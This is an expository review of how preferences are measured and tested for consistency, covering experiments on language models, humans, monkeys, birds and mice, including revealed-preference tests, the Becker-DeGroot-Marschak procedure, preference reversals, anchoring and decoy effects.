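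Some later models were more consistent when given fixed options. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average consistency scores between 0.994 and 1.000, and two much smaller models had averages between 0.953 and 0.994. In comparable experiments, people's averages ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. Offering fixed options made only the two small models less consistent.

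These scores describe consistency within one conversation. In the standard version, the prompt for each decision included the model's earlier answers, which it could use as a guide. Wang and colleagues also found that assigning a model an occupation did not affect the consistency of its budget choices but did change its choices in other economic games. A model could therefore pass GARP in every role but have different preferences in each. The finding that roles don't affect consistency may not hold generally, since Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent.

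In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured preferences more directly by asking twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, answering with a single token and no written reasoning. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with exp(z_i/T) as the worth of option i. When a model's internal scores are public, researchers can therefore read a utility scale from them without estimating it from repeated choices.

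The models almost always ranked the investments transitively and rejected those that were worse in every respect. All twelve were averse to risk, to varying degrees. But moving an investment within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior investment to a pair could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The score for answering "A" evidently reflects the label and its position as well as the investment, so treating it as pure utility is a mistake when two options are close.

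### Prices on moral answers

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the budget method to moral opinions. Thirty-nine models available in October 2024 rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. After one free round, they had to choose from lists of 100 sets of answers that satisfied a budget. In one round, for example, the answers might have to satisfy

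2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

where q₁ is the answer to the first statement. Agreeing one point more with that statement then costs two points of agreement elsewhere. Over 160 rounds, Seror changed which statement was expensive and whether agreement or disagreement used up the budget.

Seror compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers facing the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the random choosers. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would be expected to score that high, so it is likely that some of the seven were more consistent than chance, but not that all were. The other 32 had no clear advantage over random choice. One model's output described its choices as random, and several models chose "Option 1" throughout, which was equivalent to choosing at random because the lists were in random order.

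Even the seven models were not very consistent, and the lowest index among them was only 0.333. Seror notes that a list of 100 options may leave out the answer that a consistent model would have chosen, which lowers the scores. Seror's estimates of the models' ideal answers were mostly close to the midpoint of the scale, which Seror takes as a sign of neutral moral views. But random picks from lists this balanced would probably give similar estimates.

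Newer models are more consistent on moral questions, though still not reliably so. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports tests of five models on choices between moral principles. Each model faced six sets of short scenarios that differed in how serious the stakes were, and each set was presented in two orders, making 60 cases in total. A single ranking of the principles fitted the model's choices in 36 cases. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12. The model also chose the higher-ranked principle at least nine times in ten in only 8 of the 60 cases.

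### Medical decisions

A choice of treatment depends on the chooser's beliefs as well as its wants, which is the same difficulty as with Sam's wasabi. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models information about patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a particular condition. In separate conversations, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

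The team then looked for the costs that best explained these decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the model assigns a 30 per cent probability to illness, diagnosing it has an expected cost of 0.7, ruling it out 1.2 and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. With these costs, it should diagnose the illness when the probability is above 50 per cent and rule it out when it is below 12.5 per cent. Only the ratios between the costs matter, since doubling all three would not change any decision.

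The best-fitting costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent of the decisions of the four systems tested (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout). These figures may be too high, because the team fitted the costs to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some of the tasks. If a model deferred in 75 per cent of cases, setting the cost of deferring very low would be enough to match at least 75 per cent of its decisions, so a score in this range need not reflect careful weighing of errors.

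When the team asked the models which costs they used, the answers matched only 24 to 58 per cent of their decisions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most consistent with its fitted costs but the least consistent with its stated ones. Asking about a specific patient did not generally improve the match. A model's decisions are therefore a better guide than its stated costs to how it trades missed illnesses against false alarms.

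Telling the models the true probability of illness raised their consistency to between 90 and 99 per cent. It also changed the penalties that their decisions implied, making them act as if deferring were worse. The information was supposed to change only their beliefs, so the penalties estimated beforehand were not fixed properties of the models. When the team instead specified the penalties to use, the models usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little, some too far, and some the wrong way.

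### Whose goal it is

A subject can make perfectly consistent choices in pursuit of someone else's goal. For example, an accountant who hates risk may invest a client's money boldly and pass GARP. With language models, the experimenter sometimes sets the goal. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes tests of four standard axioms of rational choice, two of which concern lotteries. For those two, the researchers told the models to act as money-maximisers. Passing those tests shows that a model can follow the instruction, not that it would prefer more money without it.

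Developers can also train a preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched the target. Andrews proposes penalising models during training for inconsistent choices, using 1 minus the CCEI as one of the penalties. This could make models harder to exploit, but their consistency on similar tests would then be weaker evidence that they had the preference before this training. Andrews also stresses that consistent goals may be bad, and cites work by Mazeika and colleagues that found unappealing goals in coherent models.

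### The textbook answer

Language models are trained on a great deal of economics writing, and may recognise an experiment and repeat what was written about it. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, looked for signs of this in a dictator game, where the model offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the open models tested offered close to half, whatever the size of the sum, and the team estimated that these models were more averse to inequality than people typically are.

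The models' explanations suggest that some treated this as the better-known ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the offer is refused. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 per cent was that offers of 40 to 50 per cent are commonly accepted. Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing, and its explanation was that the other player would probably take something rather than nothing. Neither reason makes sense here, because the proposer loses nothing if the offer is refused. Both seem to be recalled from discussions of the ultimatum game, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

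The offers also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving away about 6 per cent when it advised the player making the offer, but offered about 51 per cent when it took that player's part in an otherwise similar description. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, many offers fell towards zero.

The team thinks the disguise worked partly by steering models away from what they had read about such games. But the disguise also replaced a person who might receive a gift with an institutional buyer seeking a discount. Someone who shares money generously might well refuse a bank a discount without being inconsistent. A better test for memorised answers would disguise the game but keep a recipient to whom generosity makes sense.

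Models can make mistakes on a textbook problem even when they recognise it. In another experiment, models played a jobseeker who each day could either accept a permanent wage or collect unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. In early trials, many recognised this as a standard model of job search. Yet nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which leaves the jobseeker worse off for life, however patient they are.

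## What people say, and what they choose when it counts

Researchers can study some preferences only by asking about them, because people can't buy a kettle that hasn't been designed yet or the survival of a distant forest. Researchers ask people what they would pay, and check how well such answers match what people pay when they have to hand over the money. Some researchers now compare what language models say and do in a similar way, although it is less clear what a model could give up in place of money.

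### Ways of asking

The most direct question is the highest price a person would pay for something, known as her willingness to pay. At that price, she doesn't mind whether she buys it or not. Researchers can also ask people whether they would buy it at a given price, and vary the price between respondents. Ratings are quicker, but they involve no trade-off, so someone can give everything nine out of ten. Also, two people who both answer "seven" may not like the thing equally.

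In a discrete-choice survey, each question shows several products that differ in their features and price, and an option to buy none. As Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) explain in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, researchers use the choices to estimate a utility for each feature and each price. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price at which buying the product is at least as good as buying nothing. Suppose a kettle's features are worth 3 units of utility to someone, buying nothing is worth 1, and every £10 on the price takes away 0.5. She would pay up to £40 for the kettle.

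Marketing textbooks tend to recommend this indirect method because it resembles shopping. A direct question may make people think about the price more than they would in a shop, or tempt them to give a low answer in the hope of keeping the price down.

### Making one answer count

Researchers usually add stakes by asking many questions and then acting on one answer, picked at random. *Studying Food Reward and Motivation in Humans* describes a food auction in which participants get a budget, such as £3, and bid on one food after another. Only one round counts, so they can bid up to the full £3 every time. If every round counted, they would have to spread their money across rounds, and someone who had just won a chocolate bar might want the next one less. The method depends on people treating each round as if it were the only one. Researchers can add stakes to a discrete-choice survey in the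 same way, by making participants buy one of the products they chose.

In a price list, each row offers a choice between an item and a sum of money, and the sum rises from row to row. Someone who chooses a mug over £6 but chooses £7 over the mug values it at between £6 and £7. The experimenter then picks one row at random and gives the person what they chose in it. Some people switch back and forth several times, which no single value can explain, and some may switch near the middle only because it is the middle.

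### Bidding against a random price

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure in 1964 for directly measuring how much a person values an item. The participant names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the item at that price. Otherwise she doesn't buy it.

Suppose she values a mug at £6 but bids £8. If the drawn price is £7, she pays £7 for something worth £6 to her and loses £1. If she bids £4 and the price is £5, she misses a chance to gain £1. Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she can't gain by bidding anything other than £6. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when the participant does best by revealing her true preference.

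In general, if the item is worth v to her and f(p) is the probability density of the drawn price, a bid of b has an expected gain of

G(b) = ∫₀ᵇ (v − p) f(p) dp.

The slope of G at b is (v − b) f(b), so the expected gain rises as the bid approaches v and falls once the bid exceeds it. But a small mistake loses little money. If the price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10, a bid that differs from v by £e costs e²/20 pounds on average. Bidding £8 for the mug instead of £6 would reduce the expected gain from £1.80 to £1.60.

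In *Reward value revealed by auction in rhesus monkeys*, Al-Mohammad and Schultz (2020) taught two monkeys the procedure. On each trial, a monkey had a budget of 1.2 ml of water and saw a picture that stood for one of five volumes of juice. It used a joystick to set its bid on a bar that represented the water, and the computer then made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was higher, it got the juice and gave up as much water as the computer had bid. If not, it got all the water and no juice. Training took two years for one monkey and three for the other.

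Over 30 sessions of 200 trials, both monkeys bid more for larger volumes of juice. The team also had them choose between the full water budget and some juice with less water, and used these choices to work out how much water each volume of juice was worth to them. These values correlated with the bids at 0.91 for one monkey and 0.79 for the other, though the second monkey bid too much for small volumes.

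The team calculated that random bids would have earned more than 80 per cent of the best possible reward, and saw this as a limitation of the procedure. But most of that reward was the 1.2 ml of water that a monkey would have received even if it never won. The best possible bids would have earned the first monkey the equivalent of about 1.34 ml a trial, only 0.14 ml more. The monkey earned about 0.12 ml of that extra amount and random bids would have earned 0.03 ml, so by this measure it did far better than chance, though for a very small reward.

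In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) found that experienced monkeys' bids for the same volume of juice varied from trial to trial. Bids for different volumes tended to rise and fall together, as they would if the monkeys' desire for juice were changing. Some dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the picture of the juice on trials with higher bids, even when the volume was the same, so the variation was not just unsteady handling of the joystick. But the bids also depended on where the cursor started and rose after a win, and neither factor has an obvious connection to what juice is worth.

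Bids and choices can agree in people as well. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, researchers used 24 people's choices to find which bundles of two goods each person liked about equally and which they preferred to others. The participants later generally bid similar amounts for bundles they liked about equally and more for bundles they preferred.

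### When people misunderstand the rules

The procedure reveals a person's true value only if she understands it or learns from experience. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested this with a card that participants could exchange for $2, so its value was known. They asked participants for the lowest price they would accept for the card, then drew a price at random. The best answer was $2, but only about one person in six came within five cents of it on the first attempt.

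Cason and Plott think many participants believed they would receive the price they had named, as in an ordinary sale. Asking for more than $2 would then make sense. Bull, Courty and colleagues broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). An incentive-compatible procedure can therefore give wrong values even when people have clear preferences and want to earn as much as they can.

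### How far stated prices overshoot

People usually say they would pay more than they actually pay, a difference called hypothetical bias. In a 2001 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. A 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies found that the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to about 2.6.

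Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of goods and services that people buy for themselves, leaving out public goods such as nature conservation. They found an average bias of 21 per cent, so people who would really pay £10 would say about £12.10. Indirect methods such as discrete-choice surveys had a larger bias than direct questions, by about 10 percentage points. The studies may have differed in other ways too, but this result gives little support to the textbook belief that indirect methods are more accurate.

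The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing. One likely reason is that people answering a survey can ignore their budget, which matters more for a bicycle than for a bar of soap. A survey can therefore rank products correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. If people overstate what they would pay for a £10 product by 10 per cent and for a £100 product by 30 per cent, the gap grows from £90 to £119.

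Stated answers predict purchases best when the product is cheap and people can easily judge how useful it would be. Researchers can improve the predictions by asking people how sure they are. In a 1997 experiment on donations to remove old roads near the Grand Canyon, Patricia Champ and colleagues found that far more people said they would donate than donated. When they counted a "yes" only if the person was completely certain, the two rates were similar.

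Warning people about the bias before they answer sometimes helps. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1999 that a long warning removed the bias. In List's sports card auctions, though, a warning worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers. A warning may also just lower people's answers, in which case a match with real payments would be partly luck.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

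Hypothetical bias affects how much people say they would pay, but it need not change which option they prefer. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that changing the question can reverse people's order of preference. The study used pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, where each bet was worth about $3.95 on average, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

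Slovic and Lichtenstein had previously found that choices depended mainly on the chances of winning, while prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. They therefore expected many people to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. In the first and third experiments, they gave the lowest price at which they would sell a bet they owned. In the second, they gave the most they would pay to play a bet. The table gives the percentage of all responses.

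| | 173 people, selling prices, imaginary bets | 66 people, buying prices, imaginary bets | 14 people, selling prices, real bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet, priced it higher | 8.5 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | 42.5 | 27.1 | 32.1 |
| Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | 3.1 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Chose long shot, priced it higher | 45.9 | 34.1 | 38.1 |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

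Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether careless answers could explain the results. They assumed that each response reflected a true preference but was sometimes wrong, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. They used the four percentages in each column to calculate p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet. The result was above 0.25, the maximum possible, in every experiment. The nearest possible value of p is one half, at which the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, one was nearly 14 times as common as the other.

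The third experiment was designed to get the most careful answers possible. Each participant made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the last round. They then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Six of the 14 always priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet, and five sometimes did.

The experimenter then tried to talk these 11 people out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more only after the experimenter showed how they could lose points as the stamp collector loses money. Suppose someone prices the long shot at 500 points and the safer bet at 390, but would rather play the safer bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for 500, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 390. She has lost 110 points and has no bet. The last two people refused to change anything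 and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but don't adjust enough for the long shot's poor odds and so overprice it. Choosing between bets involves no such starting point. Results from both experiments fit this explanation. In the first, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected value, while prices for the safer bets were 7 cents below theirs. In the second, larger prizes raised the price of the long shot but did not make people choose it more often. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found similar reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas, which they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

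### The economists' attempt to make the effect vanish

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that they had designed their experiments to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They aimed to rule out possible explanations for the earlier results, including weak incentives, indifference, confusion and the possibility that participants might have suspected the earlier experimenters, who were psychologists, of deceiving them.

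In Grether and Plott's first experiment, one group got a flat fee and another played for real money, with one decision picked at random to count. People who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time in the flat-fee group and 70 per cent of the time in the group playing for money. The opposite reversal occurred in 11 and 13 per cent of cases, respectively. Grether and Plott concluded that the effect was real and that none of the explanations they had tested could account for it.

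A remaining technical objection came from Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, who proved in 1987 that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure is sure to reveal the value a person places on a gamble only if that person follows expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk. Someone who doesn't follow it might name a misleading price even though her preferences form a consistent ranking. But the objection can't explain the reversals with imaginary bets, where no price was drawn.

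Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) avoided this problem by using the prices only to decide which bet a person would play. They also added choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. If someone prices a long shot at $5 but takes $4 over it, that price was too high. About two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth came from intransitive choices.

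Reversals become less common with practice. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether found them in the first round of an auction, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices. Randomness also plays some part, and Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both randomness and the response method. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for random variation in people's preferences and still found a systematic conflict between choices and prices. People's choices were fairly consistent with each other, as were their prices, but choosing and pricing seemed to involve different ways of thinking.

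### Buying and selling prices

People also tend to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half a group of students and let the whole group trade. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, and the typical buyer would pay less than $3. The researchers called this the endowment effect and attributed it to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

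Plott and Kathryn Zeiler replied in 2005 that the gap might come from how the experiments were run. A seller who thinks she will receive the price she names will ask for too much, and a buyer who thinks she will pay the price she names will offer too little. Both mistakes widen the gap. Plott and Zeiler trained people in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Buyers and sellers then put similar values on the mugs.

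Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but found one for the lotteries that people had priced in the practice rounds. In *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, Bartling found a gap even among participants who understood a price-list version of the procedure. Misunderstanding probably makes the gap larger in many experiments, but it can't be the only cause.

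### Arbitrary anchors

In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, such as a keyboard or a bottle of wine, and then bid for the products under rules that made it in their interest to bid the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth bid an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth bid an average of $16.

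Yet nearly all the students bid more for the keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The students knew which product they liked more, but were unsure what either was worth in dollars, so a random number could move all of a student's bids up or down together.

Later experiments have usually found that anchors affect valuations less than the threefold difference for the keyboard suggests. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little or no effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods or accept for lotteries. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) made it obvious to a large sample that the starting price for a bottle of wine was random, and found that it had no clear effect. Some people in other experiments may have taken the number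 as a hint about the real price, which would be sensible if they didn't know what the product usually cost.

### Distorted or constructed

One reading of these results is that people have preferences but some methods distort them. Plott argued that people discover what they want through practice and feedback, so someone answering a single unfamiliar question may not yet know what they want. On this view, researchers should train participants, repeat the task and give more weight to later answers.

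On the other reading, which Slovic favours, people often construct their preferences when asked, and the method of asking influences the result. But everyone prefers $10 to $5, and someone who buys the same coffee every day can probably remember what she likes, so the claim applies mainly to unfamiliar options and difficult trade-offs, such as putting a price on a gamble or a forest.

The mistakes with the $2 card clearly support the first reading, because the participants knew what the card was worth. The two students who defended their reversals are harder to explain this way. They understood the conflict and had nothing left to learn about the bets, but they saw neither answer as the mistake.

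The effect of practice is weaker evidence that people discover their own preferences than it seems. If practice helps people find their own values, their bids should settle at the same level whatever prices they see in the meantime. Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested this in 2003 with repeated auctions and found that bids tended to move towards the prices in earlier rounds. Some of the consistency people gain in a market may therefore come from its prices and not from preferences they already had.

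## Experiments that change the options or the chooser's state

If people partly construct a preference when someone asks for it, the other options on offer may affect the result. Researchers test this by measuring a subject's preference between A and B, adding a worse option C, called a decoy, and checking whether the preference between A and B has changed. The answer matters to anyone who uses choice tests. Bateson (2004) points out in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests* that animal welfare researchers usually assume a preference between two options would stay the same if more were available.

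### What should stay the same

Suppose a subject chooses A on 60 per cent of trials and B on 40 per cent, and then a third option, C, is added and takes 10 per cent of choices. Under the constant-ratio rule, A and B keep their ratio of 3 to 2, so A should get 54 per cent and B 36. Regularity is a weaker requirement, which says only that adding an option must never increase the share of choices that an existing option gets. A split of 58, 32 and 10 would break the constant-ratio rule but not regularity. A split of 70, 20 and 10, an example from *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017), would break both.

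The constant-ratio rule follows from extending the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists, as the psychologist Duncan Luce did in 1959. If each option i has a fixed worth w_i, the chance of choosing it from a set S is

P(i from S) = w_i / Σ_j w_j,

where the sum runs over all the options in S. A new option increases the sum, which lowers every other option's share in the same proportion.

A sensible person can break this rule. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus starts running on the same route. Under the rule, she would now take each a third of the time. More likely, she will still take the train half the time and split the rest between the buses, which doubles the ratio of train to red bus. Bateson thinks something similar may have affected the experiment in which mink pushed weighted doors. The mink valued a pool far above toys,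 but both offer play, so the toys might have been worth more to them without the pool. They also used the raised platform to dry off after swimming, so it might have been worth less without the pool.

Breaking regularity is harder to explain this way, though the dinner guest who takes an apple only when there is also an orange breaks it.

### How a decoy could help one option

In Bateson's example of how a decoy could work, options A, B and C each have a score on two features, and higher scores are better.

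| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Second feature | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Total score | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Sum of ranks without C | 3 | 3 | |
| Sum of ranks with C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An animal that adds up each option's scores finds A and B equally good, whether or not C is there. If it instead ranks the options on each feature and chooses the one with the lowest sum of ranks, A and B tie without C, because each ranks first on one feature and second on the other. When C is added, it ranks between A and B on the first feature, which pushes B down to third. It ranks last on the second feature, so the ranks of A and B there stay the same. B's sum is now higher than A's, so the animal chooses A.

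C helps A because it is worse than A on both features but beats B on one. A decoy with scores of 10 and 30 would help B instead. Comparing options one feature at a time may take less effort than combining the features into a single value, and it usually gives a similar answer, so natural selection could have favoured it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) also derives the decoy effect from changes in the options' ranks on each feature.

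### Random choices that look like a decoy effect

A decoy can also change the ratio of choices between A and B even if the animal doesn't compare features. Suppose an animal picks its favourite on 60 per cent of trials and goes left on the other 40 per cent because of a side bias. If the experimenter randomises the positions, those 40 per cent split evenly between the options on average. With two options, the favourite gets 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of choices and its rival gets 20.

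Suppose an animal picks its favourite 60 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random among all the options. With two options, the favourite gets 80 per cent of the choices and its rival 20. With three, the favourite gets about 73 per cent and its rival 13, so the favourite's share of the choices between those two rises to about 85 per cent. With ten options it would be 94 per cent. The share rises because the extra options absorb some of the random choices, even though it looks as if the animal likes its favourite more. Bateson calls this random dilution.

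If an animal makes some of its choices at random, adding an option can change the ratio between its choices of the original options, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. This doesn't break regularity, the rule that adding an option should not increase an existing option's share of all choices, because the favourite's share falls, in this example from 80 to 73 per cent. A violation of regularity is therefore better evidence that the animal is comparing the options.

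### Birds, bees and slime moulds

In all seven experiments on foraging animals that Bateson lists, a third option changed the preference between the other two. Honeybees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar, and their choices broke the constant-ratio rule. Gray jays chose between feeding stations with different numbers of raisins at the end of wire tunnels of different lengths, and their choices broke regularity. Hummingbirds broke regularity in two of four experiments, and in both the third option reversed their preference. Hummingbirds in the other two experiments, and starlings in one, broke only the constant-ratio rule. Bateson considers random dilution a possible explanation for the starling result and one of the hummingbird results.

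*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* cites an experiment in which the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no brain, changed its preference between foods when researchers gave it more foods to choose from. Ant colonies choosing a nest did not change their preferences in this way in some situations.

Rivalan and colleagues found no violations in mice either. They gave 15 mice a choice of four water dispensers that differed only in drink size or only in how often they gave a drink. Making the two worst dispensers slightly more rewarding did not detectably change the preference between the best two. But with only one feature, a worse option can't come between two better ones, so ranking could not have produced an effect. The mice also always had four dispensers, so random dilution could not have produced one. The result suggests that decoys are less of a concern when options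 differ in only one way.

### Beer, gambles and televisions

In the best-known experiment on people, Huber, Payne and Puto's *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), 153 business students chose between products described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, which made it worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

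Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to help by 9.2 percentage points on average. Researchers call this increase the attraction effect. Students' choices broke regularity in 18 of 24 comparisons, although they picked the decoys only about 2 per cent of the time. The range of quality ratings may partly explain the effect, because a decoy that stretches the range makes the 20-point gap between the original beers look smaller. It can't be the whole explanation, because decoys that stretched the range further had no larger effect.

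The effect was much weaker within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the share choosing the favoured option fell only from 56 to 53 per cent. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students simply repeated their earlier answers.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the options. In several experiments, they gave one feature either as a number or as a picture. They showed the chance of winning a gamble as a percentage or as part of a disc, and a television's picture quality as a rating or as a photograph. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the option the decoy was meant to help.

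| | Number, no decoy | Number, decoy | Picture, no decoy | Picture, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | 14 | 28 | 24 | 26 |
| Other gambles, 791 people | 21 | 37 | 34 | 35 |
| Televisions, 240 people | 33 | 57 | 53 | 35 |

People hardly ever chose the decoy in either format, so they evidently noticed that it was inferior in the pictures too. Frederick and colleagues argue that pictures and direct experience don't allow the kind of comparison that produces the effect. Across their 38 studies, they found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers, and in none of the 27 in which people had to see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number. For example, adding a mouldy orange to a choice between an apple and an orange made almost no difference. Adding a diluted grape drink seemed to make people less keen on the normal one,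 though this could have been chance.

Random answers complicated one of Frederick and colleagues' larger studies, in which 4,033 people had to answer a question before they could go on reading a web page. When the quality of the televisions was given as a number, 16 per cent chose the decoy, and the share choosing the option it was meant to help was 29 per cent without the decoy and 28 per cent with it. The researchers assumed that everyone who chose the decoy had answered at random, and that each of the other options had received the same number of random answers. After they removed these answers, the option's share was 10 per cent without the decoy and 23 per cent with it. With photographs instead of numbers, the corrected shares were 8 and 7 per cent. The effect with numbers therefore appears only after the correction, but it agrees with the results of their smaller studies.

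Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, also had trouble reproducing the decoy effect, finding it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. It may still occur in shops. Bateson cites an experiment that increased sales of an expensive brand of baked beans by adding small cans of the same brand that cost more for their size. This result is compatible with those of Frederick and colleagues because prices and can sizes are numbers. The decoy effect in people seems to be real but mostly limited to options that people compare using numbers.

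### Hungry starlings

Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them. If the options are foods, adding one changes how much the animal has eaten by the time it chooses. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) asked whether this difference in food intake could explain decoy effects in animals. A change of state can make preferences look inconsistent when they aren't. Someone may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later, without having circular preferences.

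Researchers trained starlings to peck coloured keys for food. The birds' main choice was between a large reward after a long wait and a small one after a short wait. Each of two decoys gave half as much food per second of waiting as either main option. But when the 60-second pause between trials is included, one decoy supplied four times as much food per second as the other.

| Option | Units of food | Wait | Food per minute, including the pause |
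|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

If starlings compare features, adding the slow decoy should make them choose the large reward more often, since it gives the same amount as the decoy but sooner. Adding the small decoy should make them choose the quick reward more often, since it gives more than the decoy after the same wait. Hunger could have the opposite effect, because birds trained with the small decoy get less food, and a hungrier bird may care more about getting the larger reward.

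The team first tested hunger without any decoys. They gave ten starlings free food in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large reward more strongly when they got less free food.

They then trained 12 other starlings with each decoy in turn. Six got only the food they earned, and they tended to prefer the large reward more strongly when training with the small decoy, as the hunger explanation predicts. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). For the other six, the team added enough food to make the total the same with both decoys, and found no significant difference (p = 0.68).

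The birds chose between the two main rewards both with and without the decoy on display. Within the same training, when the birds' food intake was the same, displaying the decoy had no detectable effect in either group. The team found apparent violations of both rules only when it compared choices across the two trainings, and only in the group whose intake differed. For example, the quick reward got a larger share of choices with the slow decoy on display than with no decoy on display during training with the small one. This would count as a violation of regularity if only the options had changed, but the birds were also better fed during training with the slow decoy.

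With six birds in a group, the team could easily have missed a modest decoy effect. They also analysed the two groups separately, and a clear result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. Two other findings strengthen the case for hunger. Preference changed in the opposite direction to the one expected if the birds were comparing features. The change also grew during each session in the group with unequal intake, as the difference in food built up, but not in the other group.

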